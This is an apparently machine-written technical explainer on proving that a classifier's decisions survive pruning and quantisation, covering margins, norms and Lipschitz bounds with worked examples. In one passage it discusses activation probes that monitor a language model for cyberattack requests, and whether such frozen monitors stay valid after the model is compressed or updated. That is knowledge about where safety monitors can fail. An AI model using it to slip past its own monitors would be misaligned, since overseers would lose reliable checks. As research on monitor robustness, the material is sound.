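# Guarantees that a classifier's decisions survive model compression

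## Compression, internal activations and what a guarantee can promise

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Model compression reduces the memory and computation a trained network needs. Its two most common forms are pruning, which removes some of the network's parameters, and quantisation, which stores or computes its numbers at lower precision. Both change the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, so both can change the answer. Developers usually accept a compressed network when its accuracy on a test set is close to the original's. Researchers also look for conditions under which the decisions provably stay the same, using ideas from formal verification and numerical error analysis.

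The *reference network* is the network before compression, and the *compressed network* is the pruned or quantised version that a developer deploys in its place.

### Layers, activations and the downstream classifier

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset to each result and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers that a layer passes on are its *activations*. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a *logit*, and the decision is the class with the highest logit. The *margin* is the highest logit minus the next-highest.

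One can cut a network at any layer and treat it as two functions. The encoder $\phi$ turns an input $x$ into the activations $\phi(x)$ at the cut, and the *downstream classifier* $h$ turns those activations into scores, which determine a decision. The downstream classifier may be all the remaining layers, a final linear layer or a separate probe, which is a small classifier that someone trains on the activations to answer a question of their choosing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini language model and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The simplest design takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word), averages these sums over the prompt and compares the result with a threshold.

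A probe of this kind is usually older than the network it ends up reading. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, sets out the situation formally: someone trains $h$ on the activations $\phi(x)$ of the reference network, freezes it, and then applies it to the activations $\phi'(x)$ of an updated network. Such a *frozen probe* keeps its own weights, so only the change from $\phi$ to $\phi'$ can change its decision (in Duan's tests quantisation alone seldom did much damage). The remaining layers of the network are in a different position, because the developer normally compresses them as well. Writing $h'$ for their compressed version, the change in the scores splits into two parts:

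$$h'(\phi'(x)) - h(\phi(x)) = \big[h(\phi'(x)) - h(\phi(x))\big] + \big[h'(\phi'(x)) - h(\phi'(x))\big].$$

The first bracket is the original classifier's response to altered activations, and the second is the effect of compressing the classifier itself. A guarantee for a frozen probe has to control only the first bracket, while one for the whole network has to control the sum of the two.

### How quantisation and pruning change a network

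Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest point on a finite grid. The standard scheme, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) review in *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks*, divides the number by a step size $s$, rounds the result to an integer, and clamps that integer to the range the available bits can hold. Multiplying the integer by $s$ gives an approximation of the original number. An integer offset, called the zero-point, can shift the grid, but we take it to be zero here.

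With 4 bits and a grid symmetric around zero, the integers run from −7 to 7. Let the step be 0.1, so the grid covers −0.7 to 0.7. The weight 0.31 becomes 3.1, rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.3, an error of 0.01. The weight 1.23 becomes 12.3 and rounds to 12, which is out of range, so it is clamped to 7 and comes back as 0.7, an error of 0.53. Rounding changes a number inside the range by at most half a step, here 0.05, but *OneComp* (2026) notes that this limit fails for a number outside the range. If the step is doubled to 0.2, the large weight comes back as 1.2, but the small one comes back as 0.4, and its error grows to 0.09. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) treats the choice of step size as this trade-off between clipping error and rounding error.

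The guarantee a classifier can be given depends heavily on whether its weights or its activations are rounded. Weights are fixed, so subtracting the old matrix from the new one after conversion gives the exact error. Activations, and therefore their rounding errors, depend on the input. *Static* quantisation fixes the activation step in advance from a sample of calibration inputs, so a later input may produce an activation that falls outside the range and is clipped. *Dynamic* quantisation recomputes the step at run time, which can avoid clipping but makes the half-step limit on rounding error vary from input to input.

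*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) explains the shorthand engineers use for these choices: W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Under W4A16, the software expands the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, whereas under W8A8 it multiplies in 8 bits. Engineers can also round a language model's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists the cache's width separately, as in W4A4KV4. Weight-only quantisation still changes the activations without rounding them, because the network computes them from altered weights.

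Pruning comes in two main kinds. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, often the smallest ones, and leaves every matrix the same shape. Structured pruning shrinks the matrices by deleting whole units such as neurons, channels or attention heads. *EdgeMark* (2025) points out that on a general-purpose processor a zero takes as much memory and as many clock cycles as any other number, so unstructured pruning saves neither without special support. *PQuantML* (2026) describes a compromise, N:M pruning, which removes N weights from every consecutive group of M, leaving a regular pattern that hardware can use.

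Structured pruning also makes activations harder to compare because it removes neurons. If the reference network has 512 activations at some layer and the compressed network has 500, we cannot subtract one list from the other, and a frozen probe that takes 512 inputs cannot run. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), a method for comparing a network with its compressed version, puts a zero in the place of each deleted neuron. The zeros contribute nothing to later layers, and the two lists correspond position by position again.

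### Measuring the shift

The *activation shift* is the difference between the compressed and reference networks' activations at the same layer on the same input, $\delta(x) = \phi'(x) - \phi(x)$. A norm reduces this list of numbers to one. If the reference network produces the activations (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the compressed network produces (2.3, 0.6, 0.5), the shift is (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the vector, is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Its maximum norm, the largest entry ignoring sign, is 0.4. A bound on the shift must specify the norm, because small changes in thousands of activations can produce a large Euclidean norm even when the maximum norm is small.

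How far the scores move in response depends on the downstream classifier. A function $f$ has *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le K\,\|u - v\|$$

for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$, so that its output moves by at most $K$ per unit of movement in its input. The constant is global if the inequality holds everywhere and local if it holds in a stated region. ReLU has global constant 1, but its local constant on a region of negative numbers is 0, because the output there never moves. For a matrix, with Euclidean length on both sides, the smallest valid constant is the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Constants multiply when one function feeds another, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Two layers with constants 3 and 2 have a joint constant of at most 6.

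A linear probe with weights (1, 2, 2) has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the Euclidean length of its weight vector, so a shift of length 0.5 can move its score by at most 1.5. The shift in the example moves it by 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, a third of what the bound allows, because the shift does not point in the probe's most sensitive direction. Any bound that uses the length of the shift but ignores its direction is loose in this way. A bound can also be loose because it uses a larger constant than necessary. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, where earlier work had used 1, so bounds calculated with the old value are still valid but four times looser than they need to be.

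### Agreement, correctness and robustness

Three properties of a compressed network are easy to confuse. *Decision agreement* means that it chooses the same class as the reference network. *Correctness* means that it chooses the true class. *Input robustness* means that small changes to the input, such as faint noise added to an image, do not change its decision. *CEG4N* (2022) formalizes decision agreement as top-1 equivalence, which holds when two networks give the same class the highest score on every input in a given set. This definition does not use true labels, so a compressed network can satisfy it while repeating every mistake of the reference network.

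Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, work out how much weaker. If two networks are each right on 60% of inputs, the share on which both are right cannot exceed 60%. Each is wrong on 40%, so at most 80% of inputs can have at least one of them wrong, and at least 20% must have both right. Everything in between is possible:

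| Share of inputs | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 20% |
| Only the reference network right | 0% | 40% |
| Only the compressed network right | 0% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 40% | 0% |

In the last column, the two networks disagree on four out of five inputs but have identical accuracy. Real compressed networks disagree with their originals far less, but some of the changes normally cancel out in the accuracy score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed language model scored exactly the same as its baseline. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right.

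Even a full table of which images the original and compressed networks classify correctly misses some of their disagreements. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) compared ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with an 8-bit version on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, since the 8-bit version corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. Yet 4.07% of decisions changed, or about 320 images. On the remaining hundred or so, the two networks must have chosen different wrong classes.

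Robustness is independent of the other two properties. A network that assigns every input to the same class is perfectly robust but useless. Robustness also does not automatically survive compression. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives a small example in which a property that holds for the original network fails once the network's precision is reduced. But if the reference network makes the same decision throughout a region of inputs, and the compressed network agrees with it at every point in that region, not just at the centre, then the compressed network also makes that decision throughout the region.

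### What a certificate adds to running both networks

For a single known input, running the original and compressed networks and comparing their predicted classes shows whether the decision survived compression. A mathematical bound cannot improve on this test for that input, and it may fail to confirm a decision that did survive.

The comparison is exact only if the runs are reproducible. Rane checked this first by repeating the reference run, which gave logits identical to the last bit on all five models tested. Changing the batch size or the number of processor threads changed no decision. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, a study of how far one text classifier can shrink, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran the uncompressed model with other batch sizes or orderings, and none of 2,294 decisions changed. Decisions can still depend on the hardware. Rane cites work by Shin in which the same 8-bit model gave identical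 decisions on two devices only when both used the same low-level integer routines. The test therefore has to run on the software and hardware that will serve the model.

Running both networks after deployment would defeat the purpose of compression, because the reference network would still have to process every live input. Developers therefore test beforehand on a sample, which supports a statistical conclusion. Some of Rane's full-precision conversions changed no decision on 7,854 images, which gives 95% confidence that the rate of change is below 0.04% for images drawn in the same way. This result doesn't show whether the decision on any particular new image will change, and it doesn't cover images of another kind. Singh's certification of a compressed model is also statistical. A test shows that average accuracy differs by less than a tolerance fixed in advance, but individual answers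 may still change.

A *certificate* in the stricter sense is a proof that a stated decision stays the same for every input, or every activation shift, in a stated set. It becomes necessary when the set is too large to enumerate. An image region in which only ten pixels vary, each over 256 brightness levels, already contains about $10^{24}$ images. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) set out to prove that $|f'(x) - f(x)| < \epsilon$ for all $x$ in a region $X$, where $f$ and $f'$ are the outputs of the two networks. Such an upper bound is called a *deviation bound*. Their tool can verify the claim, refute it with a counterexample, or run out of time and return "unknown". An "unknown" result reflects a limit of the method and is not evidence that a decision changes.

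A method is *sound* if it never certifies a decision that can change. A sound method can still be useless, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose the reference network computes $2.1x$ and the compressed network computes $2x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives the intervals [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1] for the difference. The true difference is $0.1x$, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both bounds are sound, but if the decision can tolerate any difference smaller than 1, only the second certifies it. The first is *vacuous*, meaning true but too weak to be useful, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same $x$.

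Soundness also depends on modelling the deployed network correctly. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), verification methods built for standard networks are not sound for quantised ones, whose arithmetic rounds at intermediate steps. A developer may not need a proof that covers every input. Li and colleagues define a weaker certificate that covers at least a stated fraction of the input region but may not cover rare inputs.

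The stated set may also include different compressions of a network. Rane built an 8-bit ResNet-50 twice, changing only the 256 images used for calibration, and the two builds disagreed on 3.44% of inputs. Comparing the first build with the reference network therefore does not show how the second will behave, so each new calibration requires new testing. A certificate that holds for every activation shift up to a given size covers both builds on the inputs it specifies, provided that someone can show that neither build shifts the activations by more than that size.

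## The margin a decision needs to survive a shifted activation

A decision survives compression if the chosen class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than the activation shift can reduce the gap. For a linear classifier, this condition is exact. Most of the theory comes from research on input robustness, but the same algebra applies to activations.

### A linear classifier

Write $u = \phi(x)$ for the reference network's activations and $u + \delta$ for the compressed network's. A linear classifier gives class $j$ the score $w_j \cdot u + c_j$, where $w_j$ is a list of weights and $c_j$ a constant. If it chooses class $a$, its lead over another class $b$ is

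$$m_{ab}(u) = (w_a - w_b)\cdot u + (c_a - c_b).$$

A frozen classifier keeps its weights and constants, so the shift changes the lead to

$$m_{ab}(u+\delta) = m_{ab}(u) + (w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths. A shift of Euclidean norm at most $r$ therefore lowers the lead by at most $r\|w_a - w_b\|_2$, and class $a$ stays ahead of $b$ under every such shift if

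$$m_{ab}(u) > r\,\|w_a - w_b\|_2 .$$

The decision is safe if this holds for every competitor $b$. Dividing the lead over each competitor by the length of the corresponding weight difference gives the distance from $u$ to the boundary with that competitor. The smallest of these is the distance to the nearest decision boundary, which may belong to a class other than the runner-up. If one class trails by 2 with a weight difference of length 5, its boundary is 0.4 away. If another trails by 3 with a weight difference of length 10, its boundary is 0.3 away.

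No better condition is possible for someone who knows only $r$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, an algorithm for finding small input changes that alter a decision, give the shortest shift that reaches the boundary:

$$\delta^* = -\frac{m_{ab}(u)}{\|w_a-w_b\|_2^2}\,(w_a-w_b).$$

The shortest activation shift that produces a tie is exactly as long as the safe distance, and any further movement in the same direction changes the decision. Because a tie can go either way, the decision is guaranteed to survive only if the shift is strictly shorter than the safe distance.

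The bound can become loose again if some shifts are impossible. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove that the bound is attained for linear classifiers, but refine it for images whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. ReLU activations are similarly restricted because neither network can produce a negative one. If the worst shift would push an activation below zero, the true safe distance is larger than the formula gives.

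If the developer has also compressed the final layer, the condition uses that layer's compressed weights to compute both the lead on the reference activations and $\|w_a - w_b\|_2$. If class $a$ still leads by more than $r$ times this length, the decision survives both the shifted activation and the compressed final layer.

### What the length of a shift leaves out

For example, if $w_a - w_b = (3, -4)$, which has length 5, and class $a$ leads by 2 on some input, the safe distance is 2/5 = 0.4. If compression shifts the activations by (0.4, 0.3), the shift has length 0.5, so the condition does not certify the decision. Yet the lead changes by 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0, because only movement along (3, −4) affects the lead and this shift is perpendicular to it. A shift of (40, 30), a hundred times as long, would also leave the lead at 2. A shift of (−0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4, would reduce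 it to zero.

A bound on the norm has to allow for the worst direction. In this example, a shift of length 0.5 can leave the lead anywhere between −0.5 and 4.5, but only about a fifth of the possible directions make it negative. With hundreds of activations, a random direction would almost never line up so closely with the weight difference.

Compression errors do not point in random directions, however. Khan and Tiwari compared each item's margin in their text classifier before and after weight rounding. They computed margins from log-probabilities, which gives the same values as using logits. The new margin was roughly the old one plus a constant of −0.02 at 8 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits, so coarse rounding lowered margins on average. Even unbiased errors would lower them somewhat, because whichever competitor gains most becomes the new rival. At 3 bits the linear fit explained only 39% of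 the variation in the new margins, too little to predict the margin of a particular item.

Weight rounding does allow a proof that uses the direction, because a developer knows the weight errors exactly. Suppose the activations come straight from a linear layer whose input $v$ is the same in both networks, and rounding adds an error matrix $E$ to its weights. The shift is $\delta = Ev$, and the lead changes by

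$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot Ev = \big(E^{\top}(w_a-w_b)\big)\cdot v,$$

which is at most $\|E^{\top}(w_a-w_b)\|_2\,\|v\|_2$. Bounding the length of the shift first gives $\|w_a-w_b\|_2\,\|E\|_2\,\|v\|_2$, which is never smaller. If the columns of $E$ are (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0), the first bound is zero for every $v$, and the second is $2.5\,\|v\|_2$. A ReLU between the layer and the classifier can destroy this cancellation by letting one coordinate of the shift through and blocking the other.

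*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) estimates how far, and in which direction, quantisation moves the boundary between two classes, and compares this shift with the input's distance from the boundary. Both estimates divide by the same local slope, so their ratio is the change in the lead as a fraction of the original lead. This is a diagnostic for inputs run through both the original and quantised networks, and it gives no guarantee for other inputs.

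### Other norms and shifted logits

A limit on rounding error usually applies to each activation separately, so it bounds the maximum norm of the shift. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to this case. If the $p$-norm of the shift is at most $r$, the lead falls by at most $r\|w_a-w_b\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $q$-norm is the *dual* of the $p$-norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. In the example this sum is 7 for $w_a-w_b$, so the decision is safe if each activation moves by less than 2/7. The shift (−2/7, 2/7) produces a tie.

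Converting a maximum-norm bound to a Euclidean one can make the required margin larger than necessary. If each of 1,000 activations moves by at most 0.05, the Euclidean norm of the shift can reach about 1.58. For a probe that reads only one of those activations, with weight 1, the Euclidean condition requires a margin of more than 1.58, while the maximum-norm condition requires only 0.05.

The same reasoning covers a developer who has compressed all the remaining layers and can bound only the change in the logits. Choosing the highest logit is itself a linear classification of the logits, with a weight difference of 1 for class $a$, −1 for class $b$ and 0 elsewhere. This vector has a sum of absolute values of 2 and a length of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives two rules:

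- The decision survives if the margin exceeds twice the largest change in any single logit. Kiseleva states this rule for quantised classifiers whose original decision is correct, but the argument doesn't depend on correctness.
- The decision survives if the margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ times the Euclidean norm of the logit change. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this version for changes caused by moving the input.

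*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives both as cases of one formula. The decision survives if the $p$-norm of the logit change is less than $2^{1/p}/2$ times the margin. The change reaches this limit when the chosen class's logit falls by half the margin and its rival's rises by the same amount, which leaves the two tied.

| What the bound $r$ limits | Size of (3, −4) in the dual norm | Safe distance at margin 2 | Logit margin needed |
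|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 4 | 0.5 | more than $r$ |
| Euclidean norm | 5 | 0.4 | more than $\sqrt{2}\,r$ |
| Largest single change | 7 | 0.286 | more than $2r$ |

Which logit rule requires the smaller margin depends on how the logits change. If one logit moves by 1 and the others don't change, the Euclidean rule requires a margin above 1.41 and the single-logit rule requires one above 2. If all 1,000 logits of a classifier move by 0.1, the Euclidean rule requires about 4.47 and the single-logit rule only 0.2. If every logit rises by the same amount, the margin doesn't change, so both rules require a larger margin than necessary.

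Compression can also change a class's probability without changing which class wins. *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) proves this with an example in which quantisation changes two logits from $(a, 0)$ to $(a-\delta, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is less than $a/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the first class still wins, but its probability drops from 88% to 55%. A system that acts only above 80% would act before quantisation but not after, so its decision needs a margin measured from that cutoff.

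### Probes with a threshold

A binary probe with score $s(u) = w\cdot u + c$ and threshold $t$ is a two-class linear classifier in which the second class always scores $t$. Its weight difference is $w$, its margin is $|s(u) - t|$, and the decision survives every shift of norm at most $r$ if

$$|s(u) - t| > r\,\|w\|_2 .$$

If a probe averages its score over the tokens of a prompt, $r$ only has to bound the norm of the average shift. A single token's activation can shift by much more than $r$ if the other tokens' shifts compensate. The guarantee assumes that the threshold doesn't change, and it covers individual decisions, not the false-positive rate at that threshold.

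The condition also applies when the margin is measured on the compressed network. If that network's score is more than $r\|w\|_2$ from the threshold, the reference network's score must be on the same side, because the two networks' activations differ by at most $r$. A deployed system can check this for each live input without running the reference network, provided $r$ is a valid bound for that input. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a related method for language models that accept or reject a case. Cases whose accept and reject logits are too close go to the 16-bit reference model. The cutoff comes from counts of observed disagreements, so the guarantee is statistical.

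The share of inputs in the uncertain zone varies greatly with the data. Khan and Tiwari found that 4% of items from their classifier's own task family had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of items in public test sets. In Kiseleva's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, rounding weights to 6 bits changed 5.3% of all decisions but 24.5% of those close to a boundary.

Some applications produce small margins by design. In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) study recommendations such as the smallest change that would turn a rejected application into an accepted one. This smallest change puts the applicant just past the boundary. On ADULT, a dataset of census records, one quantisation method chosen for its accuracy invalidated 12.1% of these recommendations.

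### Nonlinear classifiers and pairwise constants

If the downstream classifier consists of several layers, with scores $f_j(u)$, the lead $m_{ab}(u) = f_a(u) - f_b(u)$ no longer changes in proportion to the shift. It still cannot fall faster than its Lipschitz constant allows. If $L_{ab}$ is such a constant for the lead itself, the decision survives every shift of norm at most $r$ when

$$m_{ab}(u) > L_{ab}\,r \quad\text{for every competitor } b.$$

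Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this directly from the definition. The lead starts at $m_{ab}(u)$ and falls by at most $L_{ab}$ per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before the distance $m_{ab}(u)/L_{ab}$. In the linear case, the smallest valid constant is $\|w_a-w_b\|_2$, which gives the earlier condition. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) calls $L_{ab}$ a margin Lipschitz constant. A certifier can calculate these constants once and store them, as in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). Checking a decision then takes one comparison per competing class.

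A simpler method uses one constant $L$ for the whole list of logits and requires a margin above $\sqrt{2}\,L\,r$. Another adds the separate constants of the two logits. Both are sound, but they allow for the chosen class's logit falling at its fastest while its rival's rises at its fastest, even if no single shift can do both. Let $w_a = (13, 6)$ and $w_b = (10, 10)$, so the difference is again $(3, -4)$. With a margin of 2, the pairwise constant of 5 gives a safe distance of 0.4. The first method, with $L$ equal to the spectral norm of the two rows together (about 19.8), gives only 0.071. The second adds constants of about 14.3 and 14.1 and gives 0.070. Shifts in this example tend to change both logits by similar amounts, which largely cancel in the margin, and only the pairwise constant accounts for this.

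Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, bounds how far rounding moves the activations entering the last layer and multiplies that bound by a factor close to $\|w_a-w_b\|_2$ at ordinary precision. For rounding inside the last layer, Murray adds a term based on $|w_a|+|w_b|$, because the computer rounds the two logits independently, so these errors do not cancel the way errors in the shared activations can.

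The constant only needs to hold for activations the shift can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko use a local constant, valid within some distance $R$ of the starting point, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond $R$. Suppose the margin is 2 and the constant is 4 within distance 1, but 3 within distance 0.6. The larger region certifies shifts up to 2/4 = 0.5. The smaller region would give 2/3, but its guarantee is capped at 0.6, which is still larger than 0.5. In their experiments, the local pairwise constants were up to eight times smaller than those obtained from global constants for each logit. This gain combines the effects of using local instead of global constants and of bounding pairs of logits instead of each logit separately.

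A certificate needs a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score estimates the local constant statistically from sampled gradients, which makes it usable on large networks, but an estimate that is too low can certify an unsafe decision. The margin alone can't replace the bound, because multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any decision or safe distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than one built to have a small constant, yet lose it within a far shorter distance.

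Tsuzuku and colleagues used a small convolutional network, trained in the usual way, to estimate how much each step of such an argument understates the input change a network can withstand. The margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant was smaller than the smallest successful input change their attack could find, by a factor of about 1.8. Using the global constant instead reduced the result by another factor of 1.13. Replacing the global constant with the upper bound they could calculate from the layers reduced it by a further factor of about 40.

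## Carrying a compression error through the layers with Lipschitz bounds

The margin conditions assume a bound $r$ on the activation shift or on the change in the logits. A bound that covers untested inputs has to come from the weights, and the standard way to derive it is to track the error through the network one layer at a time.

### The error after one layer

Layer $k$ of the reference network maps activations $u_{k-1}$ to $u_k = \sigma(W_k u_{k-1} + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU. The compressed network has weights $W_k' = W_k + E_k$ and activations $u_k'$, so the shift after layer $k$ is $\delta_k = u_k' - u_k$. Both networks receive the same input, so $\delta_0 = 0$.

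Adding and subtracting $W_k'u_{k-1}$ splits the change before the ReLU into two parts:

$$W_k'u_{k-1}' - W_ku_{k-1} = W_k'\delta_{k-1} + E_ku_{k-1}.$$

The term $W_k'\delta_{k-1}$ is the shift from earlier layers after it has passed through the compressed weights, and $E_ku_{k-1}$ is the new error from this layer's own weights. ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|W_k'\|\,\|\delta_{k-1}\| + \|E_k\|\,\|u_{k-1}\| + \|e_k\|.$$

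The matrix norm here is the spectral norm. The last term, $e_k$, is the error from rounding the layer's activations, and is zero if the developer compresses only the weights. Rounding has no Lipschitz constant, because two almost equal numbers can round to grid points a full step apart, so its error is added separately.

Adding and subtracting $W_ku_{k-1}'$ instead gives a mirror version, with the reference network's weight norm and the compressed network's activations:

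$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|W_k\|\,\|\delta_{k-1}\| + \|E_k\|\,\|u_{k-1}'\| + \|e_k\|.$$

A developer who has recorded the reference activations can use the original version before deployment. The mirror version suits a running system because it uses the compressed activations, which the system computes anyway. If the weight norms are stored in advance, the system can bound the shift on a live input without running the reference network.

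Either version is valid for any layer, but combining the reference weight norm with the reference activations is not, because this drops the term $E_k\delta_{k-1}$. For example, suppose a network has two layers of one neuron each, the input is 1, and compression changes both weights from 1 to 1.1. The output rises from 1 to 1.21. Both valid versions give exactly this shift of 0.21, while the invalid combination gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20, which is too small. Using compressed values for both can also give too small a bound. If both weights instead shrink from 1 to 0.9, the output falls by 0.19, but the bound is only 0.18.

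Zeroing a weight can raise a matrix's spectral norm, so the reference norm is not a safe substitute for the compressed one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm 1.41, and replacing the −1 with zero raises it to 1.62.

### The product bound and its growth with depth

Applying the inequality to the last layer, then to the one before it, and so on back to the input gives a bound for the whole network:

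$$\|\delta_L\| \le \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{L}\|W_j'\|\Big)\big(\|E_k\|\,\|u_{k-1}\| + \|e_k\|\big).$$

The bound multiplies each layer's new error by the norms of all the later layers. Yahyati and colleagues derive the mirror version as a telescoping sum. Starting from the reference network, they quantise one layer at a time from input to output, so neighbouring networks differ in a single layer. The differences between neighbours add up exactly to the total change, and only the bound on each difference is an inequality. When layer $k$ changes, the layers before it are already quantised and the layers after it are not, so its term combines compressed activations with reference weights. Starting at the output instead gives the original version.

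Suppose each compressed layer has spectral norm 2, each weight change has norm 0.02, the reference activations entering each layer have norm 1, and the network does not round its activations. The error bound is 0.02 after one layer, 2 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.06 after two, and 0.14 after three. After $L$ layers it is $0.02(2^L - 1)$, which is about 82 for twelve layers. Half of this comes from the first layer's error, which doubles eleven times.

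If these activations are logits, the Euclidean margin rule requires a margin above 0.2 for the three-layer network and above 116 for the twelve-layer one. The twelve-layer network's error bound of 82 is vacuous for activations of this size. If the compressed activations also have norm 1, they can't be more than 2 away from the original activations, and the product bound already exceeds 2 at the seventh layer.

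The growth depends on whether the spectral norms are above or below 1:

| Spectral norm of every layer | Bound after 3 layers | Bound after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 82 |

The bound loosens most through the repeated multiplication by $\|W_j'\|$. This multiplication is tight only if the shift reaches every layer in the direction that layer stretches most and the ReLU then blocks none of it. For example, two layers with matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$ each have norm 2, so the product bound for the pair is 4. But the second layer reverses the first layer's scaling, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Repeating the pair six times gives a twelve-layer network with a true constant of 1 and a product bound of 4,096.

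Replacing $\|E_ku_{k-1}\|$ with $\|E_k\|\,\|u_{k-1}\|$ also loosens the bound, but this effect doesn't compound across layers. If it makes every layer's new error five times too large, the final bound is five times too large at any depth.

### Bounds for pruned weights

When a developer prunes a layer without adjusting the remaining weights, $E_k$ contains the removed weights with their signs reversed. If pruning removes $n$ weights, each of size at most $t$, then $\|E_k\|$ is at most $t\sqrt{n}$. For example, if pruning removes 10,000 weights of size at most 0.01, $\|E_k\|$ is at most 1. Calculating the spectral norm of $E_k$ directly usually gives a smaller number than this bound.

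In *Revisiting hard thresholding for DNN pruning*, Pitas, Davies and Vandergheynst (2019) use this kind of argument to study how pruning affects accuracy on new data. If pruning one layer changes that layer's output by at most $C$ on the training set, the network's output changes by at most $C$ times the product of the later layers' spectral norms. They call the resulting guarantee "quite pessimistic" because this product grows exponentially with the number of later layers.

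They also tested the predicted pattern by pruning one layer at a time, at levels up to 95%, in two small convolutional image classifiers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of layers between the pruned one and the output. This agrees with the form of the bound but provides little evidence of its size, since they measured accuracy and not the shift. Depth may not be the only cause, because the layers near the output include the fully connected ones, which they found in the same experiments to be highly redundant.

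For pruning in every layer, Pitas and colleagues use a 2017 result by Neyshabur and colleagues for ReLU networks without offsets. If the input has norm at most $D$, and each weight change is at most $1/L$ of that layer's own norm, then

$$\|\delta_L\| \le e\,D\,\Big(\prod_{i}\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i}\frac{\|E_i\|}{\|W_i\|},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. (They print $D^2$, which cannot be right for small inputs, because halving the input to such a network halves the shift.) This formula uses reference norms throughout and is still sound, because the factor $e$ covers the terms that mixing the two versions would drop. Each compressed norm is at most $1 + 1/L$ times the reference norm, and $(1+1/L)^L$ is always below $e$.

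The drawback is a much larger bound. If the reference norms in the twelve-layer example are also 2 and the input has norm 1, the formula gives about 1,340, compared with 82 from the layer-by-layer calculation. Most of the increase comes from estimating each layer's activation norm by multiplying the norms of the layers before it, whereas the earlier calculation used the actual value of 1.

A bound for neural controllers has the same weakness. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, considers networks that turn a robot's sensor readings into control signals. Second-order pruning uses second derivatives to estimate which weights can be removed with the least effect on a layer's output. The proof uses only the norm of the weight change, so it covers any other change to one layer as well. It assumes activation functions that map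 zero to zero and have Lipschitz constant 1. For an input $s$ and a network without offsets, changing layer $k$ moves the control signal by at most

$$\|E_k\|\,\|s\|\prod_{j\neq k}\|W_j\|.$$

Offsets in the layers before $k$ add terms to the bound. Everything except $\|E_k\|$ is known before pruning, so an engineer can calculate how large a weight change the largest acceptable control error allows. In the twelve-layer example, however, the bound is about 41 no matter which layer changes. If only the last layer changes, using its measured input norm of 1 gives a bound of 0.02.

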